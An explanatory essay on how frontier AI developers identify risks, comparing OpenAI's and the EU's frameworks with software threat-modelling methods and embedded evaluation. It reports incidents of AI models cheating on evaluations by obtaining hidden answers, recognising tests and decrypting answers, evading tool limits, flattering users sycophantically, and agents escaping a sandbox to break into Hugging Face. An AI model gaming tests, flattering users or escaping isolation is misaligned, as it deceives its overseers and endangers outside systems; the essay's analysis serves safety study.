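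The legal list is therefore longer than OpenAI's own, but that doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI tests for more risks. A law can require a developer to add a heading before anyone has invented a good test for that risk. The heading still has some value, because a regulator can ask each year what progress the developer has made under it. The EU Code also has a procedure for identifying risks beyond its four headings.

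OpenAI's own list is due for revision. In version 2 of its framework, the company expected to update it before any of its models reached a Critical level. In August 2026, after one of its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to develop the framework further and to involve outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023.

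OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework in September. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and linked to that framework as the threshold's source. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training. The changes OpenAI described in August concern monitoring, alignment and security. They would improve its response to a danger it already tracks, but they don't address whether it tracks the right dangers.

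### How the lists differ from STRIDE

STRIDE's categories come from a definition of security as six properties, which lets some defenders argue that every breach fits a category. AI developers pick their risk domains without such a definition. They choose harms, or abilities that could lead to them, because these seem severe enough to matter and, in OpenAI's case, possible to measure.

OpenAI's three Tracked Categories would be exhaustive if every severe harm caused by a model came through at least one of them. The equivalent claim for STRIDE is true by definition, because "secure" means having the six properties. But OpenAI defines severe harm by the number of people hurt or dollars lost, without reference to its categories, so a harm can be severe and fall outside all three, as the 3,000 hospital deaths do. Only evidence about how models cause harm could show that the categories are exhaustive,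 and nobody has enough of it.

OpenAI doesn't claim that its list of risk domains is complete. It came closest in 2023, when it described tripwires, but it limited these to catastrophes it could reasonably envision and said in the same passage that the list would probably need to grow. Calling a list of risk domains incomplete is therefore a weaker criticism than it would be of STRIDE, whose defenders have sometimes said that it leaves nothing out. The better criticism is that readers may assume the list is complete even though the developer never said so.

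One advantage of lacking a definition is that failures of OpenAI's list are easier to show than failures of STRIDE. Defenders of STRIDE can stretch tampering or denial of service to include almost any incident, but a severity threshold in deaths and dollars is much harder to stretch. If a model's mistakes killed 3,000 patients, nobody could plausibly classify the deaths as a cyberattack, and OpenAI would have to admit that its categories had missed a severe harm, though only after the patients had died.

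The two kinds of list also come at different stages of the work. A STRIDE reviewer starts with a heading, such as spoofing, and uses it to think of threats, whereas an AI developer starts with a threat that somebody has already described and decides whether it deserves a heading, a test and a threshold. The developer's finished list records those decisions and was never meant to help people think of new threats. Requiring risks to be measurable makes it even less suitable for that, because a good brainstorming prompt directs attention to something people have not yet worked out. OpenAI's Research Categories are closer to prompts, since they name subjects for which the company still wants to develop threat models.

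Searching for threats within a domain is more like using STRIDE. OpenAI's biological tests, for example, follow the five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Testers can work through the stages as STRIDE reviewers work through cells, and can likewise overlook a threat within one.

Software reviewers also have the advantage of examining something their colleagues built. The ticket shop's designers can draw their payment checker and decide what it should do. OpenAI designs its models but not the hospitals, banks and governments that use them, and much of the harm depends on those users. A diagram of the model would not show, for example, that 3,000 hospitals had stopped checking doses by hand.

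### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

OpenAI explains its choices more fully than most developers. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI compared twelve frameworks using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion and published their reasons for all 780 scores.

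Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On identifying risks, the median was 16% and OpenAI scored highest, at 32%. The researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company yet meets, so a low score reflects how far a company is from the practice of older industries more than unusual carelessness. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

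Nine of the twelve frameworks cover two to four risk domains, and most don't explain why they include some risks and leave out others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10% for justifying exclusions. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI and Meta with publishing criteria for including a risk, but fault both for not explaining how excluded risks fail to meet them. OpenAI's brief treatment of persuasion is a fair example of this omission.

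Cohere left out nuclear weapons and autonomous models, arguing that studies of these risks have immature methods and often lack a clear account of how harm would come about. OpenAI similarly requires that a risk be measurable, but it keeps risks that don't meet this requirement on a research list, while Cohere rejects them. Cohere still scored no more than 10% for justifying its exclusions, so the researchers evidently wanted more than a stated reason.

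The twelve developers scored lowest on finding unknown risks, all between 0 and 10%. The researchers looked mainly for open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for any serious harm rather than harms on a list. Amazon and G42 suggested that their testing might reveal new risks, and the chip company Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks", but no developer committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk. OpenAI would probably have scored higher with its 2023 beta.

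These scores measure developers' written promises, and their practice could be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but they gave no credit for it because it wasn't in the framework and might have stopped. xAI, by contrast, promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report. A score near zero for finding unknown risks therefore means that the public has no commitment to rely on, though the company may still be looking for them.

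The choice of what to measure affects the rankings too. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning, so readers can check whether they scored G42 generously.

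The assessment is also somewhat out of date. It covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and predates both version 3, from February 2026, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Its finding that no developer commits to looking for new kinds of risk may therefore no longer hold for all twelve.

Even an up-to-date score would not show how well a developer searches for new risks, because the researchers checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. A developer could raise its score by restoring the promise OpenAI made in 2023, even if it then held only a short annual meeting that identified no new risks.

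## Searching beyond the list before release

Some people who find an annual meeting inadequate still think a short list is sound, as long as somebody also runs a separate search that doesn't use it. Testers use the list to decide what to measure, and outsiders use it to check the developer's promises. The search is meant to find whatever the list leaves out. This approach accepts much of what both defenders and critics of the list say, but it works only if the search finds things the list would not and outsiders can tell a serious search from a token one.

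### A list with an open search beside it

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ask developers to start with published catalogues of known risks. Developers may exclude a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and they must record their reasons. OpenAI does the reverse, keeping a risk out of its Tracked Categories until it meets all five of the company's criteria.

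Developers would then look for unknown risks through open-ended red teaming by employees and outsiders. Both groups would have enough time, expertise and access to explore the model systematically, and developers would promise not to suppress what the outsiders found. The testers would sort their findings in stages and fully analyze only those that still looked serious.

As an example of what such a search might find, Campos and colleagues describe a model that can take in very long documents. Its developer may have judged the biological risk by what the model learned in training and overlooked what it could learn from documents a user supplies. This is a new route to a danger already on the list, so finding it wouldn't add a category. A search that found only threats like this would still be worth running, but it wouldn't show whether the list had the right categories.

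They suggest doing most of the risk analysis before training ends, to avoid delaying the model. Testers can't do open-ended red teaming that early because they need a model to test, so it happens shortly before release, when a company has the most reason to hurry.

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers against this framework and scored most of them near zero for finding unknown risks. The two papers share several authors, so the scores measure how far developers are from SaferAI's own proposal, which the industry had not agreed to follow.

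### The EU Code's procedure

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) turns a similar idea into a commitment. Every developer that signs must assess four named risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It must also look for other "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Before releasing a model, the developer has to:

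1. Compile a list of risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Sources include research, past incidents, forecasts, interviews with experts and the public, and information from regulators.
2. Analyse the nature of each risk, such as how quickly the harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it, and what in the model or its use might cause it.
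3. Decide from this analysis which of the risks are systemic.
4. Add the four named risks, whatever the analysis found.
5. Write scenarios in which each risk on the resulting list leads to harm.
6. Test the model for each risk, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

If a risk is not acceptable, the developer has to add safeguards and repeat the process. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this continues until every identified risk is acceptable. A risk that the developer never thought of at the first step therefore can't delay a release.

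The prompts for that first step are much broader than a list of risk domains. The examples range from major accidents to concentration of power and non-human welfare. For the second step, the *Code of Practice* lists 37 possible sources of risk, including unreliable performance, the number of people using a model, and using a model for something it doesn't suit. A developer who worked through these sources could well think of 3,000 hospitals relying on one model to check drug doses.

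The developer might then discard that risk at the third step, because a systemic risk has to be specific to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and an older, weaker model could also approve a dangerous dose. Somebody could reply that hospitals would trust only an advanced model with this job. The developer decides which argument is right and describes its process in a report to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary of that report.

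The Code is more flexible than OpenAI's framework about risks that nobody can measure. It requires measurable tiers for the four named risks, but developers can use other kinds of criteria for any other risk that tiers don't suit. The lack of a good test therefore doesn't justify leaving a risk off the list.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a sample policy for developers who want to follow the Code. The search for additional risks takes up a few short paragraphs and lists, while thresholds and safeguards for the named risks fill several pages. METR doesn't present the sample as ideal, and reminds developers to include every risk they select. But a company could copy the paragraphs on searching without searching very hard. The sample's most useful promise is to publish which risks the company considered and why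 it included or excluded each one, because outsiders could then dispute the choices.

### Brainstorming and attack trees

Software reviewers have several ways to search for threats without a category list. The simplest is to gather people who know the system and ask them what could go wrong. This brings out knowledge that no category heading would prompt, such as what a product owner knows about ticket prices on resale sites. The results depend heavily on who is present. Microsoft found that its early reviews worked well only with an expert in the room.

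AI developers can brainstorm too, and the Code suggests expert panels and community consultations. Participants don't need a diagram of the model. It is hard to know whom to invite, though, because a group of AI researchers may not know, for example, how a hospital pharmacist checks a dose.

Attack trees add some structure. Below the attacker's goal and the ways of achieving it, reviewers list what each way would require. Bruce Schneier popularised the method in the late 1990s. For the ticket shop, part of a tree might look like this:

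- Goal: make money from a popular concert
  - Get tickets without paying, which requires both
    - finding the address that receives payment notices (£5,000)
    - writing a program to forge a notice (£500)
  - Buy tickets and resell them at a profit, which requires both
    - opening 400 accounts (£400)
    - writing software that buys faster than fans can (£2,000)

The amounts are invented estimates of what each step would cost the attacker. When an attack needs several steps, reviewers add up the costs of the steps, and when there are alternative attacks, they take the cheapest. Forging a notice costs £5,500. Reselling is the cheapest way to achieve the goal, at £2,400, excluding the price of the tickets, which the reseller expects to recover.

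This tree leads to the resellers quickly because it starts from what somebody might want, whereas STRIDE starts from what might happen to a component. It can also suggest a defence, since reviewers who add the resale itself as a third requirement may notice that named tickets would prevent it. Comparing attacks also gives them some protection against misjudging threats, because they have to estimate how hard each attack is before they dismiss it as far-fetched.

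But somebody has to think of the goal at the top of each attack tree. Reviewers would need a different tree for a rival promoter who wants to embarrass the band, and if nobody thinks of the promoter, they have a gap much like a missing category. Attack trees also assume an attacker, so they leave out accidents like the one in the hospitals.

For accidents, engineers use fault trees, which start from a harmful outcome and work backwards to its possible causes. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation combine these with event trees, which follow the consequences of an initial event forwards, and Campos and colleagues recommend doing the same. A reviewer could put "thousands of patients receive the same wrong dose" at the top of a fault tree and ask what so many hospitals have in common. They might share a drug supplier, a reference book or an AI model.

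Fault tree analysis probably transfers to AI better than the other methods that software reviewers and engineers use, because it starts from harm in the world and doesn't require a diagram of the model. But in the experiments on car trouble, neither students nor experienced mechanics allowed fully for the branches that psychologists had removed from the fault trees. It would therefore make sense for several people to draw their own trees before seeing anyone else's.

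### Cards for new attacks

Elevation of Privilege is a card game that Shostack designed and Microsoft released in 2010. It has six suits, one for each letter of STRIDE. Most cards describe a threat, and the player has to explain how it applies to the system under review. For an ace, the player has to invent a threat of that suit's kind that isn't on any other card.

The aces encourage players to look beyond the printed examples. In the ticket shop, someone holding the ace of denial of service might think of the automated buyers who never pay. But every ace belongs to a suit, so the game can help players find missed threats within the listed categories but does little to help them find a missing category. A joker with no suit would serve the same purpose as an extra row on the STRIDE chart.

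The Code has a similar limit, in that it doesn't seem to require anyone to test a model without a particular risk in mind. Tests for each identified risk must include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours", but the stated purpose is to understand that risk better. Testers examining a model's skill at cyberattack might happen to find something unrelated, and the developer would have to consider it when it next compiled its list.

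### Testing with no set scope

In a penetration test, a company pays people to attack its system and report how they got in. The contract usually limits which systems they may attack. A red team with no set scope gets an objective instead, such as obtaining free tickets by any safe and legal means. Its members might phone the staff or look for old backups, so they could find backup tapes that the reviewers left off their diagram.

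A successful attack is also hard to dismiss. A manager who thought forged payment notices were far-fetched would probably reconsider if the testers arrived with tickets obtained that way. An unsuccessful test is much less informative, because the testers may just have lacked time or skill.

AI developers can give their testers the same freedom, but the findings usually prove less. Obtaining a free ticket is already a harm, whereas an alarming answer from a model is only one step towards harm. Testers can show that a model approves a dangerous dose, but not that 3,000 hospitals will stop checking doses by hand. Nobody can safely test whether a model's advice would lead to an outbreak. Developers have to combine the findings with scenarios of how people will use the model, so they can still misjudge a threat after testers have found it.

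### A second reviewer and the overlap estimate

A company can also ask a second reviewer to search from scratch, without seeing the first reviewer's results. The second reviewer may find threats that the first missed, and the company can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many threats both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

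Suppose one reviewer finds 20 threats, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's threats. If the second reviewer also found half of all the threats, there are about 30 in total. Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so about five remain. In general, if the reviewers find *a* and *b* threats and share *m*, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*.

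This estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold if both reviewers use the same list. They answer the same prompts and may remember the same worked examples, so they tend to find the same threats. The larger overlap lowers the estimated total, which makes the review look more complete than it is.

The table shows how far wrong the estimate can be. In each case, the first reviewer finds 20 threats and the second finds 15.

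| Case | Shared | Found in all | Estimated total | Real total | Share they think they found | Share they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 6 | 29 | 50 | 50 | 58% | 58% |
| Same list, which covers every threat | 10 | 25 | 30 | 50 | 83% | 50% |
| Same list, with 20 more threats outside it | 10 | 25 | 30 | 70 | 83% | 36% |

The calculation can only count threats that at least one reviewer might have found. In the last case, neither reviewer could have found the 20 threats outside the list, so the estimate would still be 30 if there were 200 of them.

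If one reviewer used STRIDE and the other used attack trees, the estimate would be more informative but could be too high. If they had only two threats in common, perhaps because the methods favour different kinds of threat, the estimated total would be 150. A small overlap is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a large one is reassuring only if the reviewers worked in very different ways.

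In AI, an outside evaluator serves as the second reviewer. The Code requires independent evaluators to test for each systemic risk, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. But these evaluators test for the risks that the developer identified, so they can agree with its results and miss the same risks it missed.

### Open-ended testing of AI models

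Campos and colleagues recommend OpenAI's 2024 account of testing its model GPT-4o as a good foundation for open-ended red teaming. OpenAI asked more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, to explore the model for new risks as well as test its safeguards. GPT-4o could hold a spoken conversation, and during testing it rarely but unexpectedly replied in an imitation of the user's voice. None of OpenAI's four risk categories at the time covered this. OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices in response.

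Developers also automate the search, which can cover far more situations than human testers could. In Anthropic's tool Petri, for example, one model invents situations and tries them on the model under test, while another scores the conversations. But the scoring model needs instructions about what counts as worrying, such as deception, so an open search can end with another category list. Telling it to report anything surprising would avoid this, but people would then have to read a great many harmless oddities.

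Developers can also search records of what a model has already done. Several recent discoveries came from looking at how a model behaved during a test of something else or during ordinary work.

METR (2026) tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed on software tasks before its release. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. On some tasks, the model obtained hidden information about the answers instead of solving the problem as intended. Its skill was hard to measure because the result depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account.

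Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test meant to measure how well a model finds obscure information on the web. In some cases the model recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. The test was not meant to measure whether a model would notice that it was being tested.

A third example, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), also covers behaviour outside tests. It describes cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that should have required a token or payment, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

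These discoveries show that looking beyond a test's intended result can be worthwhile, but they are weaker evidence that open searches find missing categories. Cheating, recognising tests and evading restrictions all fit reasonably well under loss of control, which is on the EU's list and several others, so they are closer to missed threats than to missing categories. GPT-4o's voice imitation is a better example of something outside the developer's categories, but it was not nearly severe enough for a list of catastrophic risks.

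### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Outside evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues this is too late. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive or undermine their developers, says tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

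Embedded assessors work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can watch models develop during training, talk to employees and identify blind spots, but acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like" access by October.

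OpenAI followed with a pilot on 16 November, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the announcement at length. The four assessors have different tasks:

| Assessor | What it examines | How open the search is |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
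| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Covers selected tests; Transluce can ask for more access |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Checks four claims agreed in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Mainly helps OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training |

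METR's task is the closest to an open search, because it includes looking for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce looks beyond the list by reviewing the tests themselves. It could report, for example, that OpenAI tests for one kind of deception but not another.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defends a more structured approach and proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. This has the same advantage as a published list, because a definite claim can turn out to be false. It also has the same weakness, since an assessor who checks only the developer's claims won't examine dangers the developer has made no claims about.

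All four assessments in OpenAI's pilot concern alignment and the safeguards around it. They leave good room to find unlisted threats, but only within that category. None is an open-ended search for severe harms the model could do, so the pilot doesn't cover fraud or hospital errors unless they involve misaligned behaviour.

The assessors also have limited access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its assessors' access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant their requests for more, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce will say which requests OpenAI declined, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise says its team of six, who will spend four months at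 OpenAI, can publicly explain the limits of their work.

Restrictions on talking to staff may do the most damage to an open search. An employee may know of a danger that is on nobody's list, and asking takes much less work than discovering it by experiment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that interviews "tell you what you're missing." She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people the company hasn't already approved, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

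It is too early to judge the pilot by its findings. Transluce was not due to begin its six weeks until early December, and it plans a more complete assessment in 2027.

### The difficulty of knowing when to stop

An open search is harder for an AI model than for a ticket shop, partly because developers can diagram the software around the model but not what it has learned or which requests will produce a dangerous answer. Assessors inside the company can at least examine the training records and the monitoring, which are easier to describe.

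A model also has far more uses than testers can try. Suppose 100 testers spend 40 hours each on a model and hold 12 conversations an hour, for a total of 48,000. If a dangerous behaviour occurs once in a million conversations, they have about a 5% chance of seeing it. After release, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about 100 times a day.

Automation helps a good deal. Three million test conversations would give a 95% chance of the behaviour occurring at least once. But this assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, since three million conversations about programming would reveal very little about drug doses. It also assumes that a person or program would recognise the behaviour as dangerous.

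Unlike the ticket shop, a model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo Research lists this as one of the main limits on testing from outside. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more of the same tests won't solve the problem. Under the Code, developers should use methods that reduce the risk of deception during tests, but nobody can be sure how well these work. Monitoring models during ordinary work inside the company is a useful additional check, as Anthropic's October cases show, though a capable model might recognise the monitoring too.

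The hardest problem is deciding when the search is finished. A chart is finished when every cell has an entry, but an open search has no such endpoint. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, and the assessors at OpenAI have six weeks or four months. These are sensible limits on time and cost, but reaching one doesn't show that the testers have found most of the risks.

A developer can still make commitments about effort that outsiders could check. It could promise a certain number of testers, say what access and backgrounds they will have, and publish how many hours they worked and how many new serious problems they found each week. If the weekly count of new problems went from nine to four, then one, then zero, there might be few left to find, or the testers might have run out of ideas. The developer could find out which by bringing in a new team with different backgrounds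 and not showing them the earlier results. If the new team soon found several serious problems that the first had missed, the developer would have good reason to delay the release and keep looking.

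## Learning about missing threats after release

A developer will miss some threats before release, however well it searches, and leave them for users, attackers or outside researchers to find. Software companies have long expected this. Many of the categories in their threat lists exist because somebody reported a flaw that the original reviewers had not considered.

### Disclosure, bounties and root causes

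In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a person who finds a flaw tells the company privately and gives it time to release a fix before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Suppose a student discovers that the ticket shop's payment checker accepts forged notices. She emails the shop, waits for it to add the missing signature check, and then publishes what she found. If other shops use the same payment checker, the flaw also gets a number in CVE, a public list of known vulnerabilities launched in 1999.

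A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for such reports. Netscape ran an early one in 1995. Bounties attract people with different habits and knowledge, who don't have to fill in the company's chart. But each bounty has rules about what it pays for, and these can repeat the gaps in the company's own list. For example, the ticket shop would probably tell somebody who reported the reseller with 400 accounts that the accounts were working as designed. When OpenAI opened a bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded problems with what its models said. Some later bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic paid people to get past a model's safeguards, but they concentrated on biological and similar weapons, which were already on both companies' lists.

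After a report describes a flaw, the company can use a root-cause analysis to find out why the flaw existed and why its reviewers didn't catch it. After a forged payment notice, the ticket shop would need to know whether its reviewers had missed the threat or misjudged it. Reviewers can't easily tell which from memory, since a threat looks obvious once it has happened. A written threat model shows whether they had listed the threat, so it is worth keeping even if it is incomplete.

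### How one weakness got its own heading

CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a public catalogue of types of flaw, which the US nonprofit MITRE has run since 2006. It has more than 900 types, far too many to cover in a two-hour review. OWASP's Top Ten, first published in 2003, lists only the most serious risks to web applications.

Server-side request forgery appears in both. Suppose the ticket shop lets promoters paste in the web address of a concert poster, which the web shop then fetches and displays. A promoter could instead paste in the address of one of the shop's private systems, which the web shop can reach but outsiders can't. The web shop might then display whatever it finds there.

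| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | A CVE entry describes a web server that outsiders can use to probe other machines |
| 2008 | Deral Heiland, a security researcher, shows how attackers can reach internal systems through web portals |
| 2012 | Alexander Polyakov and Dmitry Chastukhin demonstrate server-side request forgery against business software at the Black Hat conference |
| February 2013 | CWE gives the weakness its own heading, CWE-918 |
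| 2019 | An attacker takes data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One, in a breach that researchers trace to this weakness |
| 2021 | OWASP adds it to the Top Ten |
| 2025 | OWASP merges it into a broader heading, broken access control |

The flaw got a CWE heading about eleven years after the first of these records, and reached the Top Ten another eight years later. OWASP's data still showed relatively few cases in 2021, but OWASP added the heading because security practitioners had ranked it highly in a survey. OWASP reserves two of the ten places for the survey because its data come largely from tests for flaws that people already know how to find. OpenAI, by contrast, requires a Tracked Category to be measurable, which excludes dangers that experts fear but can't yet test for.

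Lists also drop categories. In 2007, OWASP added cross-site request forgery to its list of ten. In this attack, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send requests to a site where the visitor is logged in. OWASP removed the category in 2017, partly because popular programming tools had built in a defence. That was sensible for a list limited to ten categories, but the attack still worked on sites without the defence.

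A STRIDE reviewer could file the poster trick under information disclosure or elevation of privilege, so by STRIDE's standards it was a missed threat within an existing category. The new CWE heading gave reviewers a more specific prompt for it. Most additions to CWE are probably of this kind. OWASP's separate list of automated threats, which includes ticket scalping, is a better example of software practitioners adding a missing category.

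### Vulnerabilities without a specific heading

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels CVE records with categories from the CWE catalogue. It uses one placeholder for flaws that fit none of the categories it uses and another for records with too little information. The share of records with the first placeholder might show how much the catalogue leaves out.

In an old count of about 91,600 NVD records, the security blogger avleonov found 26,304 (29%) labelled "Other" and another 6,490 (7%) with too little information to classify. But the NVD uses only part of CWE, so many of the "Other" records may have fitted a heading elsewhere in CWE.

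The current share is harder to establish. *CWE Counts* reports that the placeholders have become much less common in recent years, but this could reflect better headings or just less labelling. It also reports that the number of records with no CWE label rose sharply in 2024. The database has also fallen behind. Poleg, who tracks its output, calculates that it gave severity ratings to over 90% of new records in early 2024 and to about an eighth by mid-2026, because the number of records tripled while its capacity stayed roughly the same.

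*Top25 2022, 2023 EDA* describes a more careful relabelling of the records behind two editions of MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. The number of labels in use rose from 242 to 481, so more specific labels had been available than people had used. After the relabelling, 7.4% of entries had insufficient information, 5.1% were marked "unsure" and 3.1% "cwe-research". Even if no suitable label existed for any entry in the last two groups, those groups made up only about 8% of the total.

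These percentages also depend on who does the labelling. In *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026), NVD analysts agreed with only 59.5% of the labels in a small sample from one security company, often because they thought a more specific heading was available. The percentages also count only what somebody recognised as a vulnerability. The reseller's purchases would never get a CVE number, so they couldn't appear under "Other".

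### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

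OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The model update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Willison (2025), a software developer, had found the company's first statement thin but compared this later account to a good postmortem of an outage.

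None of OpenAI's release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. The general behaviour tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

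OpenAI had published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework nine days before the rollout began. None of the framework's Tracked Categories applied to sycophancy, which has little to do with biological weapons, cyberattack or AI self-improvement. The persuasion category that OpenAI had just dropped might not have helped either, since this model mostly told people they were already right.

The framework's severity threshold may also have excluded sycophancy, although a small effect on so many people can be large in total. In a made-up example, if the update had stayed in place and led to grave injury for one in 100,000 weekly users, 5,000 people would have been hurt, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Nobody has shown that the update did nearly this much damage in the few days it was in use.

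Sycophancy was missing from the Preparedness Framework's categories, but in OpenAI's wider release process it was closer to a misjudged threat than a missing one. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it, employees had discussed the risk, and testers had noticed that something was odd. But nobody had turned this knowledge into a test that could stop the release, and the company gave its metrics more weight than doubts it couldn't quantify.

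Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the measurements looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let some volunteers try new versions early. The promise to act on qualitative evidence is more cautious than the Preparedness Framework's rule about measurable risks.

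OpenAI has also learned from limited use by its own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI published the paper on 20 July 2026, the same day its investigators linked suspicious activity on its network to a break-in at another company.

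### The Hugging Face break-in

That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. The test ran many agents, copies of a model that work through a task by themselves. They were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they found ways to communicate, got online and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research systems.

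OpenAI let two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

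The incident belonged to a category, cyberattack, that OpenAI had tracked since 2023. OpenAI had also described roughly the right threat in version 2 of the framework, 15 months before the incident. Under cybersecurity, it warned that a model able to work autonomously for long periods might bypass sandboxing (the isolation of a model from other systems) or monitoring, and so damage the company's ability to deal with every other risk.

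OpenAI seems to have misjudged where that threat would appear. It had tools for checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it used them mainly where it thought the risk was highest, on its most important training runs and on models its employees were using. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not run the tools on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

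Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the monitoring was not running because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Greg Brockman, its president, also wrote that the company had underestimated its models' "real-world cyber capabilities" (The Next Web, *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*).

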